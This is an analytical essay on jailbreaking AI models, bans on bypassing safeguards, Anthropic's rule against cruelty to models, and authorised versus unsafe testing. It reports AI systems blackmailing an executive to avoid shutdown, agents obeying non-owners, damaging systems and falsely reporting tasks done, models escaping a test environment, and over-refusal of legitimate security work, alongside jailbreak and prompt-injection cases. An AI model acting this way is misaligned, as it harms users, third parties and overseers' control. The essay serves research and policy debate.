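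Real attempts are rarely independent, which can greatly raise or lower the chance that at least one succeeds. If somebody sends the same request 200 times in slightly different words, the attempts tend to all fail if one does. In the extreme case, a method either always works or never does. If it has a 0.5% chance of being one that works, 200 tries are no more likely to succeed than one. But people also learn from their failures. If the chance of success rises steadily from 0.5% on the first attempt to 1.5% on the 200th, the chance of getting through at least once is about 87%.

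The evidence suggests that learning matters more for serious attackers. FAR.AI found that, on some models, an expert who could adapt to the results discovered about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle* reports, citing The New York Times, that researchers have often seen people get past safeguards by coaxing a model slowly and persistently. Developers can also respond to earlier attempts. When OpenAI makes a model stricter with users it has flagged, each refused request should make the next one less likely to succeed.

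Better safeguards also make jailbreaks take longer to find. The UK government reports that testers at its AI Security Institute once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, but several hours for a later generation of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies attributes the improvement to companies' investment in measures such as separate classifiers, rather than to any general gain in the models' ability. Several hours of work will discourage someone who is bored but not an organised group, and the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

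Honest testing also takes persistence, so persistence alone doesn't prove guilt. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 200 attempts has to make about 600 attempts. If she stops after 20, she will probably see none and may report that the safeguard works. Innocent users whom a classifier has blocked by mistake may also keep trying. An account with many refused attempts still deserves a closer look, and a limit on attempts makes sense for people the developer doesn't know. But the developer needs a way to lift that limit for outside testers, or they won't be able to measure the rare failures that attackers are looking for.

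### Why agents raise the stakes

Because an agent can send emails, delete files and run programs, the person it hurts may have had no part in the conversation.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to tools and messaging services. Each agent ran on its own isolated virtual machine and had lasting memory, access to email and the chat service Discord, and the ability to run commands. Some used a Claude model and others one of Moonshot's Kimi models. Each agent had an owner whose instructions it was supposed to follow, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, both as ordinary correspondents and as attackers.

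In the eleven case studies the researchers describe, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, damaged the systems they ran on and used computing resources without limit. Some accepted a false identity, and some passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't.

In one case, a researcher gave a made-up password to an agent she didn't own and told it to keep the password secret. She later asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, but she kept pressing. After asking her twice to confirm, it reset its email setup and lost access to its mailbox, without properly checking that the secret was gone. The confirmation should have come from the agent's owner, who had to deal with the result.

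Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures happen, since a single example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Their setup was also riskier than necessary, because they let the agents run commands without restriction and ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people write to an agent directly. A well-configured product should do better, though many people will presumably ignore the same advice.

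Criminals have attacked agents too. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking actor planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing environment, which then revealed the access keys it held for several companies' models. The actor used similar techniques against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The harm fell on the vendors and anyone else the actor attacked with the stolen keys.

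There is still good reason for people to test agents. *Agents of Chaos* is the product of deliberate attacks, and it gave the public an early warning about a kind of software that was spreading quickly. But those attacks targeted agents set up for the purpose on isolated machines. Someone who tries the same thing on a stranger's agent can't know what it is connected to. Even isolation can fail, and FAR.AI mentions an experimental model that escaped its test environment.

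### Whether the ban stops anyone dangerous

Criminals and armed groups already misuse these models. Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. In another, a group with apparent links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker’s Fraud Campaign* (2026) describes security company Trend Micro's research on a lone criminal who ran a mostly manual fraud for years before speeding it up with a jailbroken Google model. Former Boko Haram members said AI had helped them make more powerful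 bombs and attack with smaller, better-coordinated units.

This evidence has gaps. Juelich's study relies on what former fighters remember, and Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic found almost no misuse of Fable or Mythos models, and credits their safeguards in the case of cyberattacks, but Fable 5 had been public for only part of the summer and few customers had access to Mythos 5. Some of the misuse also did not require defeating a safeguard. In two of Anthropic's biology cases, experts doing toxin research worked on new compounds with little interference because the company had designed its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons.

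Still, usage policies don't seem to have deterred anyone in these cases. *Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations* (Aleke, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the study by pointing out that the terrorists had violated its policies. AI Frontiers argues that the same policies make honest researchers afraid to report what they find. If that is right, the ban restrains people who would report a flaw without stopping those who would exploit it.

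One good defence of the ban is that it makes enforcement possible, because a developer can close an account for the attempts alone. Since persistence works so well, responding early is much more useful than responding late.

A ban delays determined people by days or weeks, though each new account takes them some effort and gives the developer another chance to notice them. In May 2026, Anthropic banned accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to its models, including virologists who were planning to make a virus more dangerous. The operator was back within days. The platform's developers had also built it to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month on keys stolen from paying customers. Flashpoint, a security company that sells intelligence on such threats, says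 that criminals now also run altered models on their own machines, where no developer can cut off their access.

Much of this enforcement would be possible without a rule against testing. Anthropic could have banned the virologists' platform for evading its regional limits, and its rules on weapons already let it ban anyone who seeks one. The rule against bypassing safeguards matters mainly when a person has so far only probed, and has neither asked for anything that another rule forbids nor lied about who they are.

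The second reply is that the ban removes an excuse, because people the company catches can't defend themselves by saying they were testing unless they had permission. Without the ban, the company would have to argue about motives it can't see. This helps in a dispute over a closed account, but it wouldn't have helped in Mexico. The attacker there gave the excuse to Claude rather than to Anthropic, and claimed to be testing the tax authority's systems rather than Claude's safeguards. An exemption for registered testers would also keep most of this benefit, because anyone who hadn't registered before being caught still couldn't use the excuse.

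The ban probably works quite well on people who are merely curious, because they have little need to get past a safeguard and would rather keep their accounts. If it deters them, the developer has fewer suspicious conversations to examine and can spend more time on the dangerous ones. This benefit may be larger than the ban's direct effect on criminals, but nobody seems to have measured either.

These advantages are real but modest, and they have to be weighed against the reports that developers lose. In the illustrative million conversations, if a ban scared off half of the ten testers, the developer would lose five chances to hear about a flaw, while most of the hundred attackers would keep looking for it. A developer could avoid most of that loss by keeping the ban and making registration quick, free and open to its critics.

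## Why threats and abuse directed at a model are discouraged

Someone who threatens Claude until it explains how to make a weapon breaks Anthropic's rule against bypassing guardrails, and the rule would apply equally if they asked politely. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has also had a rule for people who abuse its models without trying to get anything from them. Users may not "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". OpenAI's usage policies contain no such rule, and no other large developer appears to have adopted one.

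Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) lists abusive behaviour towards its models among the matters the new version addresses, but Anthropic gave very little reason for the change. The Straits Times' *Anthropic bans ‘cruel’ behaviour against its Claude AI* notes that the policy doesn't mention model welfare, the idea that AI systems might deserve some of the protection people give to living things. Welfare is still the most likely motive, because Anthropic said the clause fits with an August 2025 feature that lets Claude end abusive conversations, which it built mainly as part of its research on AI welfare.

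Much of the press connected the clause with a project called the AI Torture Chamber, which went viral in late September. A study called *The Pain Axis* had reported that 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, all responded to an internal pattern associated with pain. An anonymous coder then amplified such a pattern and recorded what the models wrote. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) quotes the output of a small Alibaba model running on a laptop: "I feel like I'm drowning, and I can't catch my breath." Anthropic didn't mention the project, and the clause couldn't have stopped it, because the clause covers only Anthropic's own models.

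### What "sustained" and "needless" leave permitted

The policy has a single line on cruelty towards models. In the announcement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, Anthropic says the rule is meant for "extreme cases" in which users repeatedly act cruelly "with no discernible purpose". It does not apply to ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, or model testing and research.

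A user breaks the rule only if the abuse is both sustained and without purpose. A programmer who swears at Claude after it ruins her afternoon's work doesn't break it, because her abuse isn't sustained. A novelist may spend three hundred messages having Claude play a prisoner under interrogation, but the cruelty serves the novel. A safety researcher can threaten Claude all day to learn whether it becomes dishonest under pressure. The rule seems to be meant for someone who comes back every night to degrade Claude because he enjoys it, which Anthropic presumably doesn't count as a purpose.

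Someone still has to judge the purpose of a threatening or abusive message. A novelist's purpose is obvious from what she writes, but a researcher may hide hers because a model may behave differently if it detects a test. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that Anthropic did not immediately answer when asked what counts as abusive or cruel.

Anthropic should move the cruelty clause's exclusions from a blog post into the policy itself. The policy's sections on hacking and surveillance each end with a paragraph on what they don't prohibit, but the cruelty clause has no such paragraph. Users have to rely on the blog post, which the company could depart from without amending its terms.

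"Needless" is also ambiguous. Suppose a man threatens Claude for hours to get a better spreadsheet. On the announcement's reading, he doesn't break the clause, because he has a purpose. But in ordinary English, cruelty is also needless if it does nothing to serve its purpose, so he would break the clause if threats don't work. The announcement's reading is probably the right one, since Anthropic wrote it to explain the clause. Oddly, this means the clause doesn't cover coercion at all, because a person who threatens a model to make it comply always has a purpose. Other rules apply if he wants something harmful, but nothing seems to forbid him from threatening Claude for a spreadsheet.

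### How Claude ends a conversation

Anthropic expects Claude to do most of the enforcement by ending the conversation. It first gave this ability to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its consumer chat apps, and the 2026 announcement also lists Claude Code, its programming tool. Claude is supposed to end a chat only if the user asks it to, or as a last resort when the user persists with harmful requests or abuse despite repeated refusals and attempts to redirect them. Anthropic also told Claude not to end a chat when a user might be about to harm themselves or somebody else. People in a crisis can be abusive, and ending the chat could cut them off from help.

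When this happens, users face about the mildest penalty Anthropic could have chosen. They can't continue the thread, but in most cases they can start a new chat, send feedback, or edit an earlier message and try again, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*. The feature is a weak defence against jailbreaks, because an attacker can go back to the message before things went wrong.

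The company could go further under its general powers to warn, limit or ban users. TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* says nobody knows whether it will ban people for cruelty. Marks & Clerk ask whether relying on Claude itself will be enough. The gap in enforcement looks widest for businesses, because the clause covers a customer who abuses a shop's chatbot built on Claude, but Anthropic names only its own apps as places where Claude can end the conversation.

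Anthropic's evidence for letting Claude end abusive conversations came from tests of Opus 4 before its release. *Anthropic’s Claude can now end ‘persistently harmful or abusive’ conversations* (2025), a news summary, reports the company's claim that the model had an aversion to harm and showed a "pattern of apparent distress" when given extremely harmful prompts. In simulated conversations, the model also tended to end harmful exchanges when it could.

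Opus 4 behaved as if it disliked these conversations, but it would probably have produced similar text whether or not it felt anything. Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful requests and to write like a decent person, who would sound distressed in such conversations.

### The chance that a model has interests

Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* quotes an August 2025 statement in which Anthropic said it was "highly uncertain" about the moral status of its models, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. The company said it was looking for "low-cost interventions" in case they do. Its case for protecting Claude therefore doesn't depend on Claude being conscious, or even probably conscious.

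A rule against abusing a model is worth having if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the burden it places on everyone else. The expected harm prevented is the probability that abuse harms the model, multiplied by the amount of harm if it does and the share of that harm the rule would prevent. Because the rule forbids only cruelty that serves no purpose, the burden should be small, so even a low probability of harm may be enough to justify it.

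This is a decent argument, but *r* may be small too, because a determined user whose chat ends can continue in a new one. Also, if something in a conversation can suffer, ending the conversation might relieve it or might be the worst thing that could happen to it. In the simulations, Opus 4 itself ended the harmful exchanges, which is evidence for relief only if a model's choices reveal its interests.

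Some critics think *p* is zero. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer". Pope Leo XIV has taken a similar view of machines. PJ Media's *Anthropic Tells Users Not to Act in an 'Abusive or Cruel' Manner* (2026) quotes the columnist Daniel McCarthy, who considers the rule an attack on human dignity and compares language models to libraries that do their own indexing. These critics may be right that today's models feel nothing, but confidently setting *p* at zero would require a test for consciousness that both sides accept, and no such test exists.

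Suleyman's better argument is about control. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. Suleyman fears that a system trained this way will come to act as though it were entitled to freedoms and protections, and that people may then be unable to control it, which would make *c* enormous.

However, that is mostly an objection to the training. The clause restricts users and gives Claude no claim against Anthropic, which can still retrain it or shut it down. The objection applies more to the ability to end a chat, because this lets a model stop dealing with a human, though the human can start again a few seconds later. Suleyman's point is stronger when applied to the evidence, because if Anthropic teaches Claude that it may have welfare, Claude's remarks about its welfare are very weak evidence.

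Another worry is that the same reasoning would protect almost anything. The blogger thezvi, in *Arguments About AI Consciousness Remain Highly Motivated and At Best Overconfident*, supports the rule but concedes that people who keep widening their circle of concern will end up worrying about the suffering of electrons. The argument stays within bounds because the rule asks little of people. A small probability that Claude can suffer can justify asking people not to torment it for fun, but it could not justify giving up a useful safety test.

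Others object that kindness to models comes at the expense of people. Josh Albrecht, quoted by thezvi, says that advocating for model welfare competes directly with advocating for humans and animals who really do suffer. The journalist Kat Tenbarge, in Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026), sees the clause as proof that technology companies will moderate violence against AI before violence against women and minorities. Anthropic's written rules don't support that reading, since the same section of the policy also bans harassing people and making intimate images of them without consent, though this doesn't show how well the company enforces those bans. Albrecht's objection applies better to research on model welfare, which uses money and talent, than to one line in a policy.

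### What cruelty may do to the user

An older argument for restraint applies even if the victim doesn't matter morally. Immanuel Kant thought that people had duties only to human beings, but he still condemned cruelty to animals. PJ Media, citing the writer Timandra Harkness, reports that he considered avoiding such cruelty a duty to oneself, because needless cruelty dulls compassion and so makes us less disposed to treat each other well. Thezvi makes the same argument about Claude, saying that people who make a habit of being cruel to AIs will treat humans worse.

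Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT, applied Kant's reasoning to machines in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012). She argued that people respond to lifelike robots somewhat as they do to animals, so society might have reason to discourage people from abusing the robots even if the robots feel nothing.

Experiments support the first part of that argument. In *Empathic Concern and the Effect of Stories in Human-Robot Interaction* (2015), Darling and two colleagues asked people to watch a small robotic bug and then hit it with a mallet. People who scored high on a measure of concern for others hesitated longer, and this link was stronger when the researchers had given the bug a story. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2013), Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed 41 people videos of a toy dinosaur. They showed more physiological arousal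 when watching someone torture it than when watching someone treat it kindly.

But neither experiment tested whether hurting a robot makes anyone crueller to people. Darling's result could even suggest instead that a person's existing character determines how they treat the robot. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to abuse a chatbot for several weeks and others to use it normally, then compare how both groups treated people.

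The closest evidence on whether abusing a chatbot makes people more aggressive comes from research on violent video games, and its results conflict. *Metaanalysis of the Relationship between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression over Time* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 studies with more than 17,000 participants and found that violent play predicted slightly more physical aggression later. *Violent Video Game Engagement Is Not Associated with Adolescents' Aggressive Behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) studied about 1,000 British teenagers, using a method registered in advance, and found no link. A chatbot might have a stronger effect than a game, because it answers in ordinary language and users write the abuse themselves, or a weaker one, because most users know they are not talking to a person.

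If the argument about character does work, it would apply more widely than Anthropic wants, to abuse of a downloaded model on someone's own laptop and perhaps to dark fiction, which the company expressly allows. The rule may also make the problem worse. Harkness (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI*, fears that such rules will lead people to see machines as human. If cruelty spreads because its target seems human, making chatbots seem more human would make any remaining abuse more dangerous. The argument about character is a good reason for a person not to torment a chatbot, but for now it is a weak reason for a company to forbid it.

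### Whether threats improve a model's answers

Some people threaten models because they think it works. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in May 2025 that models tend to do better under threat. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested this in *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025).

In one study, five models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. One set had 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry written for people with doctorates, and the other had 100 in engineering. Each model answered each question 25 times under every version of the prompt. Some versions threatened the model, for example with a punch or shutdown, while others offered it a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars.

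Threats and tips generally made no significant difference to a model's overall score. They could raise or lower accuracy on a single question by around 35 percentage points, but the researchers could not predict which questions a threat would help. Users therefore can't make much use of this effect unless they already know which answers are wrong, in which case they don't need the model.

A smaller experiment found that rudeness helped. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and put them to GPT-4o. It answered 80.8% correctly when the wording was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude, a difference of two questions. The rude prompts used insults rather than threats, and the result may not hold for other models.

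Data from ordinary use suggest the opposite. Searchable, a company that sells analysis of how brands appear in AI answers, studied more than 8 million messages that a panel of American volunteers sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. According to Tom's Guide, it compared complaints that contained swearing or insults with complaints in plain language:

| Outcome | Abusive complaints | Plain complaints |
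|---|---|---|
| Solved by the chatbot's next reply | 24% | 35% |
| Still unsolved at the end of the conversation | 35% | 24% |

Abuse may not have caused this difference. People swear more when a task is hard or a conversation has already gone badly, and those problems are harder to solve anyway. Searchable also used an AI model to judge which complaints the chatbots had resolved. But an insult like "you useless idiot" doesn't tell the chatbot what to fix, even if it does no harm.

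The controlled experiments tested models that companies have since replaced, and they measured answers to short exam questions. They did not test whether hours of abuse would affect an agent on a long task. For everyday use, the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that threatening a model will improve its answers or that swearing at it will spoil them.

### Whether pressure makes a model less safe

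A threat that doesn't improve a model's answers to physics questions may still weaken its refusals, because answering those questions depends on what the model knows, while refusing depends on how it was trained to behave. *Call Me a Jerk* (2025) tested whether standard persuasion techniques would get GPT-4o mini to insult the user and explain how to make a regulated drug, both of which it often declined to do. Across 28,000 conversations, the techniques raised compliance from about 33% to 72%.

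None of those techniques was a threat, and most were friendly, so a company that wanted to prevent jailbreaks would gain little from banning cruelty. However, when Marks & Clerk asked Claude to explain the rule, one reason it gave was that people who keep abusing a model are often also trying to get unsafe outputs from it. That seems plausible, but Claude's answer is not evidence of how often it happens.

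Threats and abuse may carry more risk when the model is an agent. Hindustan Times reports that in the *Pain Axis* study some models deleted a user's files, or photos of the user's children, in response to the pain pattern. That is alarming, but the researchers altered the models internally, which a typed insult doesn't do. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* mentions research from June 2025 in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive after learning from company emails that he planned to shut it down. The threat was part of the scenario and nobody was being cruel, so a rule against abuse wouldn't have prevented the blackmail. The test is still a reason not to threaten an agent that has access to anything important.

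Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, supports the clause even though he doesn't think AI is conscious. Developers train new models partly on records of how people talked to earlier ones, and he would rather those records weren't full of abuse. According to TechRadar, there is no hard evidence that this is why Anthropic acted or that polite data would be better. The clause would also do little to clean up the data, because it permits ordinary rudeness, and a developer can filter out abusive chats before training.

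### Private speech and research on models under stress

Anthropic's rule is narrower than Protos suggests when it complains that the company cannot say whether Claude is a person but will still enforce politeness towards it. In Searchable's panel, 33% of users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot at least once in the year, and almost none of them would have come close to breaking the rule.

The complaint is stronger as a point about privacy. A person who types cruel things to a machine, alone, may have hurt nobody, and the company can object only because it processes what he types. Protos also mentions a report that in September Anthropic passed a Florida woman's messages to the police, and that she now faces a charge of making written threats. That case was not about cruelty to Claude, but it shows that chats may not stay private. If Claude ends a conversation and nothing else happens, the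 intrusion is slight. Having staff read people's chats to look for cruelty would be much harder to justify with the evidence now available.

Researchers have more at stake because some of their tests involve threatening a model. The blackmail result came from such a test, and developers need to know about this kind of behaviour before they give agents more access. Anthropic's exclusion for testing should keep the cruelty clause from applying to this work, but a researcher who uses threats to get past a guardrail still needs the company's authorisation. In the chat app, Claude might also end the conversation partway through a test.

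Research on welfare has a further difficulty, since finding out whether abuse harms a model may require abusing one. If the precautionary argument is sound, such a test may harm the model even when its purpose is good. Scientists who experiment on animals already have a rule to cause no more suffering than the question requires. Under Anthropic's exclusion, people who test its models don't have to meet that standard.

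## What separates an authorised test from unsafe probing

Anthropic's exemption for testing is useful only if people can tell a real test from abuse that somebody calls a test. The tester's conduct is better evidence than her stated purpose. Seven questions cover most of what to check: who gave permission, what the permission covers, whether the test can affect outsiders, whether the method suits the research question, when the tester stops, how she stores the results and whom she tells.

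### Seven questions about a test

Permission has to come from someone entitled to give it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals a less restricted Claude. In-house red teams that apply for its offensive tier must confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. The attacker who used Claude against the Mexican government told it about a bug bounty, but that did not amount to permission from the networks' owner.

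Scope is what the permission covers. The rules of Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme, treat work "in excess of granted authorization" as abuse, just like work with no authorisation. Anthropic approves work on an organisation's own systems separately from work for its customers. A security firm approved only for its own systems breaks the terms of Anthropic's programme if it uses that access on a client's network, even if the client asked for the test.

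A contained test can't reach people who never agreed to it. For offensive security work, Anthropic requires teams to use devices their organisation controls and to restrict outbound network connections. In July 2026, models in one of OpenAI's own tests escaped an isolated environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as Rai describes in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*.

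A test should do no more damage than is needed to answer its question. Anthropic bans some methods for every approved user, including denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. A tester who wants to know whether a hospital's booking system would survive such an attack should test a copy instead of the live system if she can build one.

OpenAI forbids testers from exceeding their authorisation, but by custom a tester should stop earlier, as soon as she has shown that the flaw exists. The people who collected iPad owners' email addresses from AT&T's website in 2010 seem to have gone past that point, since a few addresses would have proved the flaw. With a language model, the equivalent mistake is to request a whole weapon recipe when the first step already shows that the model will comply.

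Test results need safe storage because they may be as useful to a criminal as to the developer. Anthropic asks offensive teams for company accounts, background checks and controlled devices. OpenAI's own agents broke the principle of safe storage during training and evaluation. Rai reports that they exchanged files through public file-hosting services when they couldn't reach each other's local files.

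The tester also has to report the flaw to someone who can fix it. Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. A tester who posts a working jailbreak on a forum before telling the company does not meet this requirement, even if she was careful until then.

The developer decides permission and scope, while the other five questions depend on how the tester behaves. A test can therefore be safe without being authorised, and OpenAI's evaluation in July was authorised but unsafe.

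### Ways to get permission

Some outsiders test models under contract. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and says outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, the evaluations covered deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work, among other risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, says such assessments can confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and supply expertise the company lacks.

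Government institutes also test systems by agreement with the companies. Anthropic gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. The institutes' red teams found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release.

Bug bounties are more open to strangers, because a company can publish its terms and let people apply or simply take part.

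Verification programmes let approved users turn a model's abilities on other systems. Under Anthropic's programme, for example, an approved tester at a bank may use Claude to break into the bank's network. This doesn't give her permission to attack Claude itself, because the programme relaxes only the safeguards against hacking. The usage policy, including its ban on jailbreaking, still applies in full.

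Only the law can give an examiner access that the developer doesn't want to grant. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission examine general-purpose models through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, welcomed draft rules specifying these powers, which would let the Commission access a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the infrastructure it runs on, at every level available to the developer's own employees.

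Six companies promised in a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026 to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators negotiating from a weak position because no uniform rules exist.

### How Anthropic sorts requests about hacking

In cybersecurity, the developer has to decide about permission thousands of times a day, usually without seeing any evidence of it. Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of request:

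| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit writing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
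| Benign | Debugging, patching, analysing logs, taking malware apart | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Honest people may have reasons to make prohibited requests. Defenders, for example, regularly practise evading antivirus software to see whether an attacker could. Anthropic still prohibits requests for help with this, because it judges that answering requests in this category helps attackers far more than defenders.

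Legitimate and harmful requests are hardest to tell apart in the high-risk category because a penetration test deliberately imitates an attack. Anthropic blocks both because the classifier has no information about who is asking or what permission they have.

Developers add a safety margin because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100. Most requests for exploits score above 60, but a cleverly disguised one scores 45. A developer that blocks only requests above 60 will miss it. Lowering the threshold to 30 catches it, but also blocks a programmer whose innocent question about a login page scored 35. The range between 30 and 60 is the safety margin. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic describes the same trade-off, in which a wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent people.

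Those people include many defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models were refusing their requests at high rates. Antipov's *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (2026) draws on a TechCrunch report to explain why such refusals are a problem. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. The flaw may be unreachable in practice, or appear only in a rare configuration. After the repair, the tester has to attack again to check that it worked. A model that helps to find flaws but refuses to exploit them leaves the tester with a list of unconfirmed flaws.

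Refusals are also inconsistent. According to Antipov, people in the industry say that the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, even for verified users. Some teams have given up and switched to open models that they run on their own machines. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thinks the restrictions are pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models such as GLM. If so, American developers are losing honest customers because of the safeguards, and criminals can still use the same open models.

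But blocking only partly explains that shift. Paolo Stagno of the security company Crowdfense told TechCrunch that his colleagues prefer local models for finding and exploiting flaws because the material stays inside the company. An unknown vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars, so they might keep such work off a cloud service even if it never refused their requests.

### What verification unlocks

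Anthropic's answer for defenders is to check who they are. In October 2026 it reorganised its verification programme into three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
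| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Default limit on users | None | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An individual must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm needs evidence of its work, such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. Anthropic requires nearly everyone to accept data retention so that it can look for misuse, and it may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

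Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports a test of the effect of the first two tiers. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multi-stage hacking operations, five times each under each set of safeguards.

| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 |
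| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The model and the tasks were the same throughout, so the safeguards account for nearly all the difference. With nothing blocked, the model still failed 16 times, presumably because the tasks were too hard for it. The four successes under Defense Access are less reassuring, because that tier isn't meant for offensive operations. All four may have come from a single challenge, and ten challenges are too few to estimate how often attacks would succeed in practice.

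OpenAI's approach was at first more open than Anthropic's. In April 2026 Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, while OpenAI was adding levels to a scheme that gave users stronger abilities if they passed stricter verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The two schemes have since become much alike. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue covers defensive work and accepts individuals, who need a physical security key as well as an identity check. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, and accepts applications only from organisations. Both companies require users to have authority over whatever they test.

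Like Anthropic's, OpenAI's lower tier does little to help with offensive work. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* describes a test using requests about matters such as bypassing logins. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them, the Daybreak Blue version about 2%, and an older specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, 57.3%. These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, which count completed operations rather than answers. Under both schemes, a skilled person who works alone can't apply for the tier that would let her write an exploit with the model's help.

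### What AEF-1 requires of evaluators

Identity checks protect the public from dishonest testers, but the public also needs protection from outside evaluators who are too close to the developer they are evaluating. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published a standard on this called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce is a nonprofit evaluator that founded and chairs the forum.

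Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, goes through the standard's rules on independence and finds a gap in each:

| Subject | Requirement | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer under test must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially | A competitor may control it |
| Ownership | The evaluator must disclose a competitor's stake in it | The competitor may keep the stake |
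| Employment | The evaluator must report whether staff on the test also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Staff who left recently, former consultants and people discussing a job don't count |
| Other conflicts | The evaluator must clearly disclose relevant ones | The checklist has no specific prompt for, say, shares held by a sister |

The checklist includes a question about simultaneous employment but doesn't require evaluators to disclose job talks, and this gap has already mattered. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, assessed Anthropic in November 2026 while one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the employment question, though it seems to have disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report.

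The same month, OpenAI chose Goodfire, which Anthropic had invested in in 2025, as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't stop the assessment. Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

Other fields set stricter rules. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines may not vote on a recommendation if they have ties to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion. AEF-1 could easily adopt the journal's rule. The voting rule would be harder to adopt, because many of the people who know how to evaluate advanced models have worked for the companies that make them, and a strict ban might leave too few evaluators.

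### Whether the companies kept their September promises

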